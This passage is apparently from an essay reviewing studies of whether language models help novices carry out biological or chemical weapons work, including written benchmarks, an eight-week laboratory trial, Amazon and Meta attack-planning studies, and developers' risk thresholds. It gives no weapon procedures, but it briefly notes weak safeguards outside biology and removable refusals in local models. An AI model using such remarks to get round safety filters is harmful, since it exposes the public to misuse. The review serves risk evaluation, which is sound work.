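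The paper's main result is that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate" than novices without them (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This is another odds ratio. After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, an increase to about 3.5 times the original rate. The gain is large on either measure, but novices with models still got most of the answers wrong.

The average hides a lot of variation between tests:

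| Test | Score with internet only | Score with models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Programming task on DNA fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long virology design task | 58.2% | 53.4% |

Novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. On the virology troubleshooting test, they scored slightly above the experts' average of 22.2%. OpenAI's o3, working alone, beat 94% of experts on that test. On human pathogens, novices with models scored 41.3% and experts 31.0%. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and couldn't consult colleagues or language models, so their scores don't show how well they would do at work, but the novices' results are still remarkable.

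However, the novices often did worse than the models would have done without them. On a molecular biology test, the best model working alone scored 49.2%, experts scored 32.5%, and novices using models scored only 25.3%. Somewhere between the model and the submitted answer, about half of the available score disappeared. Most novices did try to check what the models told them, with 83% making some attempt, and about half expressed uncertainty when different models disagreed. But checking is difficult for someone who doesn't know the subject. When novices with models said they were completely certain, they averaged about 45%. (Novices without models did worse, at about 35%.)

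The long virology task was the only test on which models didn't help, and it is perhaps the most relevant one to a person who wants to fine-tune a model on documents they have collected. The researchers gave every participant the published paper that described the method. Zhang and colleagues suggest that participants therefore had to interpret the literature instead of searching for it. If so, much of the models' advantage on other tests came from finding information, and that advantage largely disappears once a person has the right document. The evidence is weak, though, because the participants' instructions accidentally left out a required section and the models sometimes refused to answer.

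### Eight weeks in a laboratory

None of these participants had to do laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site put 153 novices in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for eight weeks. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe it as the largest and longest trial of its kind. AI companies funded part of the trial through the Frontier Model Forum. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

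Active Site randomly assigned 77 people to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so some already knew the subject. Both groups could watch videos and read online forums, but nobody could post a question or message a friend. The language-model group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally block some biological questions. Everyone had four hours of general training in using language models before learning which group they were in.

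The participants then worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. There were five tasks:

1. measuring small volumes accurately with a pipette;
2. growing human cells and keeping them healthy;
3. assembling pieces of DNA;
4. producing a harmless virus;
5. measuring the amount of RNA in a sample.

The middle three tasks were the core of the trial because together they resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless, unrelated materials for each, so nobody could combine the results into anything dangerous.

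Participants also got very little guidance. They knew what counted as success, but got no protocol and only safety training. They had to work out which supplies they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used a model.

Only four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without them (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The researchers had planned the trial on the assumption that about 40% would succeed with models and 19% without. A separate panel of specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. The researchers and the panel both greatly overestimated what novices could do, even without AI.

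Results on the individual tasks were more mixed. Hong and colleagues report the success rates for cell culture and for the core sequence; the other rates can be calculated from the differences and ratios they published.

| Task | Success with models | Success with internet only | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
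| DNA assembly | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

People with models did better at four of the five tasks, but every interval in the table includes 1, the value for no effect. Cell culture gives the best evidence of a benefit. If models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in their favour about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider, at 79.7% with models against 62.5% without, and chance would produce it less often. People with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts.

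After seeing these results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and participant skill. They estimated that language models make a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this sort, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range runs from about a quarter fewer successes to more than twice as many. They put the probability of some benefit at about 86%, so language models probably helped somewhat, but the trial had too few successes to show how much.

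### Further along, but seldom finished

To measure how far people got even when they didn't finish a task, Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. A larger share of the model group reached every step except the final step of DNA assembly. For each task, they estimated a probability of between 81% and 96% that models helped people get further.

The count of 21 out of 22 is less decisive than it sounds, because the steps aren't separate pieces of evidence. Anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. The first step in each task was to start it, and models seem to have helped people get started. That could matter a great deal outside a trial, where a person who doesn't know how to begin may give up. But the advantage didn't always last. In virus production, 13% of each group reached the intermediate goal the researchers set in advance.

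The researchers had expected cell culture to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. It takes sterile technique and the ability to see whether cells look healthy, which are good examples of somatic tacit knowledge. Yet 42 of the people without models, more than half, managed it in eight weeks. This counts against the idea that such skills always need a teacher, but it doesn't show that a language model can teach them, since these people didn't use one.

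Both groups could watch videos, and both named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. People with models searched the web less than the others but still used video sites frequently. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may convey some bench skills better than a text conversation. The study therefore compared video with video plus a model, and a novice with only a model might have done worse than either group.

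As the weeks went by, participants who had the models came to see them as less helpful, while those who didn't have them became more convinced that the models would have helped.

Using the models more didn't clearly improve participants' chances of success, either. Individual use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, but neither the amount of text nor the number of uploaded images predicted success in cell culture, the only task with enough successes for this analysis. Scores on a test of non-verbal reasoning predicted it better. The estimated effect of heavier use was slightly positive, with a wide margin of error, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit. A real benefit could also have been hidden because people whose cells keep dying have more reason to ask for help.

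### Smaller laboratory studies

Two earlier pilots had different results. In one, in 2024, Anthropic tested eight people on basic biology protocols, some with a version of Claude and others with only the internet. It saw no sign of uplift, mostly because everyone did surprisingly well. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of a bottleneck than many people had suggested, but noted that the study was very small and the work fairly simple. The low completion rates in Hong and colleagues' trial suggest that the simplicity of the work mattered a lot.

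*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no experience of laboratory work tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, which takes about three days. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five had only the internet. Three people with the model and one without it succeeded on the first attempt. Even if the model made no difference, groups this small would produce a gap of that size in its favour about a quarter of the time.

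After a second attempt, four of the five people with the model had succeeded. The paper reports a final total of three successes in the other group, but its counts for the two attempts add up to two. An expert helped participants who got stuck, so the results don't show what either group could have done without that help.

The observations are more informative than the totals. Before settling on o1, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that could talk and use video. Volunteers found it distracting and went back to reading text. Its instructions also frequently included pressing a red button on machines that had none. The researchers thought that o1 with its "deep research" mode solved this problem, but people complained that reading its long answers slowed the work down.

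The UK AI Security Institute reports more positive results from its internal studies. It says that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a language model, and that those who used the model more during the experiment were more likely to succeed. It published no numbers with this statement and didn't say how a group without a model had done, so the statement is evidence that novices succeeded but doesn't show that the model improved their chances.

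Hong and colleagues found no link between use and success, which also conflicts with the institute's second finding. Neither finding shows whether using a model more would help a given person. Diligent people may ask more questions and also try harder at everything else, which would make the model look more useful than it is, while people who are struggling may also ask more questions, which would make it look less useful.

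### Why the gains shrink at the bench

The gap between results on paper and in the laboratory is real but smaller than it first appears, because the figures use different measures. The protocol and question-answering results, 4.7 and 4.16, are odds ratios, while Hong and colleagues' 1.4 is a ratio of success rates. Expressed as an odds ratio, the largest effect in their trial, in cell culture, is about 1.8.

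A more important reason is that a language model can produce the text a written task requires, so a novice can contribute very little and still hand in a good answer. The novices in Zhang and colleagues' study often made the result worse. In the laboratory, however, the novice has to do all the physical work.

The newest analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), suggests that the novices' difficulties in the laboratory came only partly from carrying out good instructions badly. It re-examines the DNA assembly task using the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Before doing any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection and decide how to join them. This can be done entirely on a computer, so a language model ought to be useful for it.

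Manual skill could not have saved the last attempts of 31 people in the original trial's model group. By Rodriguez and colleagues' count, 27 of them used the wrong pieces of DNA and the other four chose an unsuitable method. The original trial had recorded that 56 of the 60 people in this group who requested materials requested the right ones. Since only 12 went on to complete the task, nearly all of the failures seemed to happen at the bench. But many of the 56 had requested wrong pieces of DNA along with the right ones, and the notebooks showed that they often used the wrong ones.

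That leaves 29 people with a workable plan, of whom 12 succeeded, or 41%. On the original count of 56, the success rate at the bench would have been 21%. So bad advice caused some of the failures that a reader might have blamed on missing tacit knowledge. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models of mid-2025 frequently gave incorrect advice, and that models from 2026 no longer make several of the most damaging mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

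If better advice had given all 60 people a workable plan, and 41% of them had then succeeded, roughly 25 of the 77 people in the model group would have completed the task. That is 32%, compared with 18% in the internet group, which would have been a substantial benefit instead of a slight disadvantage. Most of the model group would still have failed, and 32% is probably too high an estimate, because the people who had a workable plan may also have been more capable at the bench.

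These results give some support to both sides of the argument about tacit knowledge. Brent and McKelvey can point out that part of the supposed skill barrier was wrong information, which better models can correct. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley can point to the 17 people who had a workable plan but couldn't carry it out. Her argument that novices can't evaluate the guidance they receive also gets strong support, since 31 people took an unworkable design to the bench.

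The estimate of a 1.4-fold benefit may therefore be too low for current models. The laboratory trials described here cannot show by how much, because they used models from 2025 or earlier, and the reanalysis tested the newer models' advice without giving it to novices at a bench. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials with more capable models.

All of these studies also concern biology, although Meta has run a planning exercise that covered chemical attacks as well. They tested general models, and none tested a model fine-tuned on a narrow field and run on the user's own computer. One supposed advantage of such a model is that it refuses fewer requests, but this would probably have changed the results little. Anthropic removed Claude's safeguards for its planning trials, Hong and colleagues' participants used models without safety filters, and about 90% of the novices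 with models in Zhang and colleagues' study showed no sign of trouble with safeguards.

More accurate advice could make a bigger difference. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case, partly because newer systems built for biology make fewer errors in designing experiments. Such a system might have helped some of the 31 people with an unworkable design to fix it. Its effect on the 17 who failed after getting the design right is harder to predict, because it would have had to diagnose the problem from a beginner's description.

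## What the design of these studies can and cannot show

Neither Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial nor Zhang and colleagues' study settles whether language models help novices. In the trial, 4 people succeeded with models and 5 without, whereas Zhang and colleagues reported a fourfold gain. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of proposed standards for such experiments, recommends treating a single study as evidence about one combination of people, task, setting and model.

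### Too few successes to measure a difference

Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect a real effect of a given size. It depends on how many participants succeed as well as how many take part, and very few completed the laboratory trial's core tasks.

Hong and colleagues had assumed that 18.8% would succeed without models and 40.4% with them, an odds ratio of about 2.9. On that assumption, 75 people in each group would have given the trial 90% power. But only 5 of 76 people in the internet group succeeded. The researchers calculated that, with a base rate that low, the trial had about 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3 and about 36% to detect an odds ratio of 2.

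An odds ratio of 3 would have been a large effect. The odds of success in the internet group were 5 to 71, so tripling them gives a success rate of

$$p = \frac{3 \times 5/71}{1 + 3 \times 5/71} \approx 0.17$$

or about 13 of the 77 people with models. The trial had roughly a one-in-four chance of missing an improvement of that size. An odds ratio of 2 would have meant nine or ten successes, and the trial would have missed it almost two times in three.

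"No significant difference" means that chance could easily have produced the difference the researchers saw. This can happen when a model does nothing, but also when it helps and the trial is too small to show it.

With the results in, the confidence interval is more useful than the power calculation. It runs from 0.24 to 2.62 times the internet group's success rate of 6.6%, or from under 2% to about 17%. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not triple a novice's chance of finishing the core tasks, but it provides very little evidence about whether they doubled that chance, halved it or did not change it.

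The researchers' planning assumptions were wrong mainly on two tasks. For cell culture, they had assumed 53% success without models, close to the actual 55%. For DNA assembly, where they expected models to help most, they had assumed 58.5% success without models and 85.5% with them. The actual rates were 18% without models and 16% with them.

Romero-Severson and colleagues, who ran the ten-person pilot at Los Alamos, would not try to fix this with bigger trials. They argue that uplift studies should describe how AI changes what people do, and that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for them because regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. The reanalysis of the DNA assembly task is a good argument for their view, since the researchers used notebooks and chat records to explain failures that they could not explain from the success rates. But AI companies make yes-or-no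 decisions about releasing models, some of them using uplift studies, and they can't learn how often a model helps from a description of ten people.

Researchers also have to choose how much evidence counts as a finding. *Principles and Guidelines* sets a threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, instead of the usual 0.05. In cell culture, the model group succeeded faster (p = 0.02) and had a higher success rate among people who attended nearly every session (p = 0.025), but neither result would meet that threshold. A stricter threshold protects against false alarms, but unless the trial is also larger, it makes researchers more likely to miss a real effect, which may be the worse mistake in safety testing.

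### When a fourfold gain is small

Even a precise estimate of relative uplift does not determine how many people would succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one attempt in 200 at a difficult project succeeds without a model. If a model makes success four times as likely, one attempt in 50 would succeed with it.

| | Without a model | With a model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one attempt succeeds | 0.5% | 2% |
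| Expected successes if 10 people try | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Expected successes if 1,000 people try | 5 | 20 |

How much the model matters depends on how many people would try, which no laboratory trial measures. Someone looking at the first row could fairly say that the model hardly matters, because 98% of the people who use it still fail. The last row assumes the same model but a different number of people trying, and someone looking at it could say that the 15 extra successes are the main concern if each success could kill many people.

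A trial with 76 people in one group and 77 in the other would also be very unlikely to detect this fourfold gain. The most likely result would be no successes without the model and one with it. Trials of this size are worst at measuring rare successes, which are the ones that matter if many people might try.

Multiplying a trial's result by a number of attempts is crude, because a real attempt has to get past obstacles that the trial leaves out. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if a repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift. That is a big increase in risk, but much smaller than the uplift itself. Such outbreaks have very few precedents, so the forecast is better evidence of how informed people reason than of the true relationship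 between uplift and risk.

### Novices and people with some training

Researchers running these trials have to decide who counts as a novice. Hong and colleagues set only an upper limit on laboratory experience. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, set both a minimum and a maximum. In their study for Amazon, they asked 527 non-experts to write attack plans, with and without one of the company's models. For the chemical part, participants had to have completed at least one college-level course in chemistry or a related subject, but could not have finished a degree in it.

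Gupta and colleagues left out people with no training because they could not act on a model's guidance, and people with more training because they could already plan or carry out an attack without it. The second reason is doubtful, because Aum Shinrikyo's biologists had training and still failed, and a knowledgeable chemist may lack the one thing a particular project requires. Such a chemist can ask a precise question and is more likely than a novice to notice a wrong answer. Hong and colleagues suggest that this may be why AI tools have done well in collaborations with trained researchers but did little for the novices in their study.

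If so, trials on novices understate how much a model can help the people closest to success. They will also be late to detect a dangerous improvement in models, because trained people will benefit from a better model first. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, written by one of the laboratory trial's authors, recommends piloting trials of expert uplift now. The argument for continuing to study novices is that there are so many more of them that a small gain for each could produce more successes than a large gain among a few thousand specialists.

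Novices are also easier to study because they are more similar in skill. Experts range from new graduates to professors, so a small trial could easily end up with the better chemists in one group. Researchers can avoid this by giving each expert two comparable tasks, one with a model and one without, and comparing the two results. Ten of the participants in Zhang and colleagues' study alternated this way on written questions. This design is harder to use in a laboratory, where people carry skills learned in the first task into the second.

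No trial can recruit people who want to make a weapon. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who have run uplift studies. In it, researchers describe using students or professionals as stand-ins, whose motives differ from an attacker's. Most of the people who answered Zhang and colleagues' written questions were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for good answers. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, incentives may greatly affect performance. A determined person would presumably do better than these participants with or without a model, so the measured success rates are probably too low. It is unclear whether the gap between the groups with and without a model is too small or too large.

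### A supplied laboratory and a deadline

Hong and colleagues gave their participants an equipped laboratory and materials, so they did not have to obtain or set up anything. The participants also did the tasks separately rather than as one project, and the DNA assembly was simpler than it would be in real work. A person working alone and in secret would face all the difficulties the trial removed, so their chance of success would probably be lower than the trial's success rates of 5% to 7%.

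The effect on measured uplift is harder to work out. If a model is more useful for organising a whole project than for any one procedure, the trial missed some of its value. On the other hand, banning participants from asking other people for help kept outside advice from affecting the comparison, but it also meant that only the group with a model could get questions answered. Outside the trial, people without a model could ask a person, so the model's advantage might be smaller.

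A trial also has to pick one route through a problem. One of the researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed warned that finding no uplift on that route doesn't rule out uplift on others. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue that the simplest path to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so biosecurity professionals should not rely on inexperience to stop people. The trial gives them some support, because more than half of the internet group learned cell culture in eight weeks. But only 12% to 18% of either group managed DNA assembly or virus production, so how much inexperience hinders someone depends on the skills the project needs.

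The trial also limited participants' time. The 39 sessions add up to 156 hours, and participants were not allowed to study in between. The Norwegian attacker and Aum Shinrikyo both relied on persistence, which an eight-week trial can't reproduce. More time would surely raise the success rates, but it could widen or narrow the gap between the groups. If models mainly make people faster, as the six-day lead in cell culture suggests, the internet group would eventually catch up, and a deadline exaggerates the benefit. If models help people solve problems that would otherwise have stopped them for good, the gap would keep growing after the trial ends. Speed itself could matter to someone who risks discovery with every week of work.

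### Old models and inexperienced users

The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and the companies had released newer models by the time the paper appeared in February 2026. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models give better advice, so published trials probably understate what current models can do.

Researchers can't rerun a trial on a new model as they could a benchmark, because each trial needs new participants. GovAI proposes running trials about every six months and using them to check the benchmarks. If researchers knew how benchmark scores translated into success in the lab, they could use a benchmark to estimate the effect of a model that no trial had tested. GovAI says the main obstacle is a shortage of skilled people to run such trials, more than their cost.

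The available models can also change during a trial. Participants in the laboratory trial got access to GPT-5 with about two weeks left, and Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through Zhang and colleagues' data collection. Both studies therefore measured access to a changing set of models, which is realistic but makes it impossible to attribute either result to any one model.

Search engines now include AI-written answers, so an "internet only" group may get help from AI without asking for it, which would make the measured benefit of AI look smaller. Hong and colleagues blocked every AI tool they knew of. Four of the 76 people in their internet group still admitted to occasional AI use, though excluding them changed none of the conclusions. More effective blocking also makes the group less representative of people outside a laboratory.

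Many participants were also not very good at using models. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, though a photograph could have shown the model something they didn't know how to describe. Their training had included no examples from the study's tasks. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a complete beginner with AI might show little uplift now but a good deal after six months of practice. If that is right, these trials underestimate what practised users could do.

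The evidence that better technique would help people gain more from models is mixed. Prior experience with language models did not clearly change how much people gained from them in cell culture, although the trial was too small to detect anything but a strong pattern. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices using models usually did worse than a model working alone, but on one set of very difficult academic questions they scored 27.8% while the best model alone scored 21.1%, so people sometimes add something. Better technique would help most when the model can give the right answer but the user has failed to elicit it, and it can't help when the model is wrong and the user has no way to tell.

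### Written scores as a substitute for laboratory work

Written studies are cheaper and faster than laboratory trials, and most of the evidence comes from them. But a model can raise a person's score without making them more capable. *Principles and Guidelines* warns that AI may raise scores through fluent or lengthy writing. In Zhang and colleagues' study, people with models did write longer answers with more numbered steps, and the answers were slightly less clear. Writing style can't explain the gains on the study's multiple-choice tests, but it is a real problem when an expert has to mark a plan.

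In Amazon's study, two ways of rating written plans gave very different results. Experts judged that between 19% and 69% of the plans written with a model contained expert-level instruction, depending on the type of weapon. Experts also estimated how likely the plans were to work as intended, and the lowest average estimate for each type ranged from 7% to 23%. Nobody carried out the plans, and nobody should, so these estimates are guesses.

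The marking rules probably made the plans look better than they were. Experts marked each stage as though all the earlier stages had succeeded, and they could give credit for detail they thought the writer would have added with more time. Both rules are sensible for comparing people with and without a model, since they apply equally to both groups, but they make the scores a poor guide to what would happen in a laboratory.

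Zhang and colleagues conclude that people with limited experience can now do tasks that once required years of training, such as designing experiments and troubleshooting protocols. But they acknowledge that the effect in a physical laboratory is an open question, and the laboratory trial is a good reason to expect it to be smaller there.

### Who pays and what gets published

The Frontier Model Forum, which represents several AI companies, helped to pay for the laboratory trial, and AI companies would welcome a finding that their models don't help people make weapons. The Forum and another funder, Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. This is a fair reason for suspicion, but a weaker one because the researchers were not free to choose their main result after the trial.

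The Active Site team was not trying to reassure the public. They registered the main outcome before the trial began and the analysis plan before they knew who had used a model. They lowered the standard for success in virus production after the trial had ended, but before anyone had seen the results by group, so they could not have chosen the new standard to favour one group. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the team's summary, also highlights a trend in favour of models, which a team trying to reassure the public would have been tempted to leave out.

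Unpublished studies are a bigger problem. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with researchers, nine had been published and four were under review. The other three will probably never be published, for commercial or security reasons. Only one of the 16 interviewees worked at an AI company. Another interviewee complained that the reports companies publish with their models often don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether the test was a multiple-choice exam or a planning exercise.

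The missing studies could bias the public record in either direction. A company might hide an alarming result to protect a product or because the details are dangerous, which would make the published evidence too reassuring. But companies also publish results that count against them. Anthropic reported that Claude improved people's attack plans, and Gupta and colleagues reported that Amazon's model exceeded their threshold for radiological weapons before the company modified it. The field is also small enough that the people who criticise these trials are often the people who run them. Hong and another member of the laboratory team co-wrote Paskov and colleagues' paper on what is wrong with such trials.

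### What carries over to a fine-tuned local model

None of these trials tested a fine-tuned local model, and their results can't be treated as an upper limit on how much one could help. The participants had several of the best models of the time, and a local model is usually weaker. But open models have since overtaken the ones in the laboratory trial, at least on general benchmarks, and fine-tuning might make a model better at the narrow subject its user cares about.

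The results don't set a lower limit on how much local models could help either, because a model small enough for an ordinary computer may give worse advice than the large ones the participants used, and fine-tuning can damage what a model learned earlier. The trials are therefore only weak evidence about local models, and they tested biology rather than chemistry.

Some of the criticisms matter more for local models than for hosted ones. A company can restrict a hosted model if people turn out to be better at using it than a trial suggested, but nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. Before releasing a local model, the developer therefore has to consider what users will be able to do with it after years of practice, and a trial of beginners in their first eight weeks is a poor basis for judging that.

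Most trials compare a model with the internet, but someone thinking about fine-tuning a local model could use a general model instead, so a trial should measure how much the fine-tuning adds. Three groups could attempt the same harmless but specialised laboratory task, one with only the internet, one with a general open model and one with a fine-tuned version of that model. The result would depend heavily on what the researchers tuned the model on, so they would need to decide in advance what budget, data and expertise to assume the user had.

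Trials comparing a fine-tuned model with the original would also need a lot of people, because the difference between two versions of a model is likely to be smaller than the difference between a model and no model. If fine-tuning raised the success rate from 10% to 15%, a trial with the 90% power that Hong and colleagues aimed for would need about 750 people in each group, ten times as many as they had.

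## What has been tested in chemistry itself

AI companies usually assess chemical and biological weapons risks together, but very few of their tests involve chemistry. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examines the safety documentation that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published with three leading models in spring 2025. The paper lists twelve tests, some of them versions of the same test, and only one has a label that mentions chemistry.

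The OPCW working group describes a well-known study in which researchers adapted a commercial drug-discovery model to generate tens of thousands of molecules with very high predicted toxicity. The study is a reason to worry about how easily people could find dangerous molecules on a computer. Nobody made the molecules, so the study doesn't show whether a novice could make them.

### The UK's chemistry questions

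The UK AI Security Institute has a more relevant test, which gives models more than 280 open-ended chemistry questions, and a similar set for biology. The questions cover experiment design, laboratory techniques, the output of computational tools and general knowledge. Some call for advice on an experiment that has gone wrong. For comparison, the institute had people with doctorates or equivalent professional experience answer the questions.

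| Questions | Chemistry experts | Biology experts | Best models in biology (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole set | 48% | 38% | About 61% |
| Troubleshooting only | 38% | 44% | About 83% |

The last column comes from the institute's most quoted findings, that models beat experts by up to 60% on the whole set and by almost 90% on troubleshooting. Both percentages are relative to the biology experts' scores. Those experts scored 38%, so a 60% lead means a score of about 61%.

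The institute plots its chemistry results on a chart but gives no figures for them. It writes that models have far surpassed experts in chemistry and biology, but also that performance in chemistry was "quickly catching up", so the lead over experts was probably smaller in chemistry than in biology. These results cover models released up to October 2025, and newer ones presumably do better. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos 5.1 model led on most of the company's life-science benchmarks, including in organic chemistry.

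The troubleshooting questions come closest to testing tacit knowledge, and a model can't answer them by picking from a list. But each question describes what went wrong, which a novice working alone would have to notice first. The format also puts the experts at a disadvantage, because they have only the same description as the model and can't examine the sample or repeat a step as they could in a laboratory.

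The AI Security Institute writes in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that knowledge alone is "far from sufficient" for a model to match the laboratory support a researcher with a doctorate can give. The AI-written protocols that the institute tried in a laboratory were for biology, not chemistry. AI models mark the answers to the institute's test questions, and it is still working on how to check their marking.

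Other chemistry benchmarks are further from laboratory work. *Mind the Chemical Gap*, a 2026 essay on chemical weapons and AI testing, lists several and finds that each one measures whether a model knows dangerous chemistry, can reason about it or refuses to discuss it. Refusal scores reveal little about a local model, because its user can remove the refusals.

### Chemical attack plans on paper

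At least two companies have studied how well people plan chemical attacks with and without a model. Meta did so in 2024 for Llama 3.1 405B, one of the models that Brent and McKelvey questioned. Teams of two spent six hours planning a fictional chemical or biological attack, either with only the internet or with the model as well. Meta found no significant uplift, but that model is now more than two years old. Meta's documentation for Llama 4, released in 2025, mentions expert-designed tests for chemical and biological weapons but gives no results.

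Amazon's more recent study, by Gupta and colleagues, included a separate chemistry group. In that group, the researchers compared the plans of 45 people who used the model from the start with those of 92 people who had only the internet. Of those 92, 45 then revised their plans with the model's help. The researchers counted an improvement as "material uplift" only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the rating scale, both for new plans and for revised ones.

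Chemistry did not meet that standard. Experts saw no material improvement in the science of the plans. Revising a plan with the model improved its practical, non-scientific side by an amount close to the threshold.

The experts also judged that 69% of the chemistry plans written with the model contained expert-level instruction, the highest share for any type of weapon. A model seems able to give expert-level instruction without improving people's plans much more than the internet would. But Gupta and colleagues' rule is strict, and they would record no material uplift if a model helped people revise plans but not write new ones.

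### Biology as a stand-in for chemistry

Developers have reason to concentrate on biology because a disease can spread from person to person and a chemical can't, so the worst biological attack could kill far more people. Good tests are also expensive. Amazon's study needed 46 technical experts and 32 specialists in terrorism, crime or security to mark the plans, and few companies will pay for that in every subject. According to *Mind the Chemical Gap*, OpenAI groups biological and chemical capability together and uses biological tests to assess both. The threat models in Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 also focused on biology.

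This works if models become dangerous in biology first, because the developer will then add protections before they are needed in chemistry. The UK institute's results fit that pattern, since models' scores in chemistry seem to trail their scores in biology. Amazon's results don't fit it, because only 19% of the biology plans written with its model contained expert-level instruction, compared with 69% in chemistry. Gupta and colleagues conclude that developers must evaluate each type of weapon separately.

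*Mind the Chemical Gap* argues that chemical and biological risks differ in their materials, supply chains and signs of production, so a warning system designed for biology could miss a growing chemical risk. The skills also differ, since checked chemical procedures usually work for trained people who didn't develop them, while living cells can die for reasons a beginner can't see. If chemists write down more of what matters, a model could help a novice chemist more than the biology trials suggest. But beginners in chemistry may have other difficulties that those trials never measured, in which case a model could help them less.

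The essay attributes this criticism of biological testing to the OPCW working group. The group's executive summary contains no such criticism, and the commentary the essay cites dates from November 2025, four months before the group's report. The working group suggests that companies selling synthesis-planning software could test it for dangerous abilities before release, but the analysis behind this idea is mainly about biological tools.

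The focus on biology also affects how well companies protect their models. The UK AI Security Institute found safeguards much easier to get around for harmful requests outside biology, one of the most heavily defended subjects. So a model's protections against "chemical and biological" risk can mostly cover biology.

### How developers decide without a clear answer

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain and use a known type of weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It crosses the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the scarce specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

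The definitions can change. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, reports that CB-2 previously covered assisting moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Anthropic calls the new wording a clarification, but it now refers to replacing a world-leading specialist, which sounds harder than assisting a team that already has experts.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 places the model above the lower threshold, CB-1, and below the higher one. In the summary, Anthropic writes that the model "has CB-1 capabilities", which sounds like a finding, but in the detailed discussion it writes that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether the model crosses that threshold, and that it has treated earlier, less capable models as CB-1 to be conservative.

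Hardly any of the evidence for either judgement is chemical. Anthropic's automated tests for the two thresholds are all biological. Three chemistry experts tried the model, and two of them rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's. The third gave it zero, which on Anthropic's scale means no useful information beyond textbooks or a simple web search. Three people are too few to tell how much of the disagreement came from the model and how much from what each expert asked it to do.

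The testers' comments on the model's mistakes are more useful for judging whether it could replace training. They found numerical errors, including figures that were guesses, and plans that were too optimistic until someone challenged them. People who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would expect this, although most of the testing was in biology.

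Outsiders have had little opportunity to check these judgements. The research organisation METR tested Mythos 5.1 for its ability to automate AI research, but Anthropic reported no comparable independent assessment of chemical and biological risk. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research organisation Simula, assessed how transparent and verifiable the documentation for Anthropic's previous models was, and compared it with earlier Anthropic documents and some from OpenAI and Google. Simula did not test the models themselves.

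OpenAI also acted as a precaution in July 2025, when it began treating ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks, as "High" in its joint biological and chemical category. It said at the time that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

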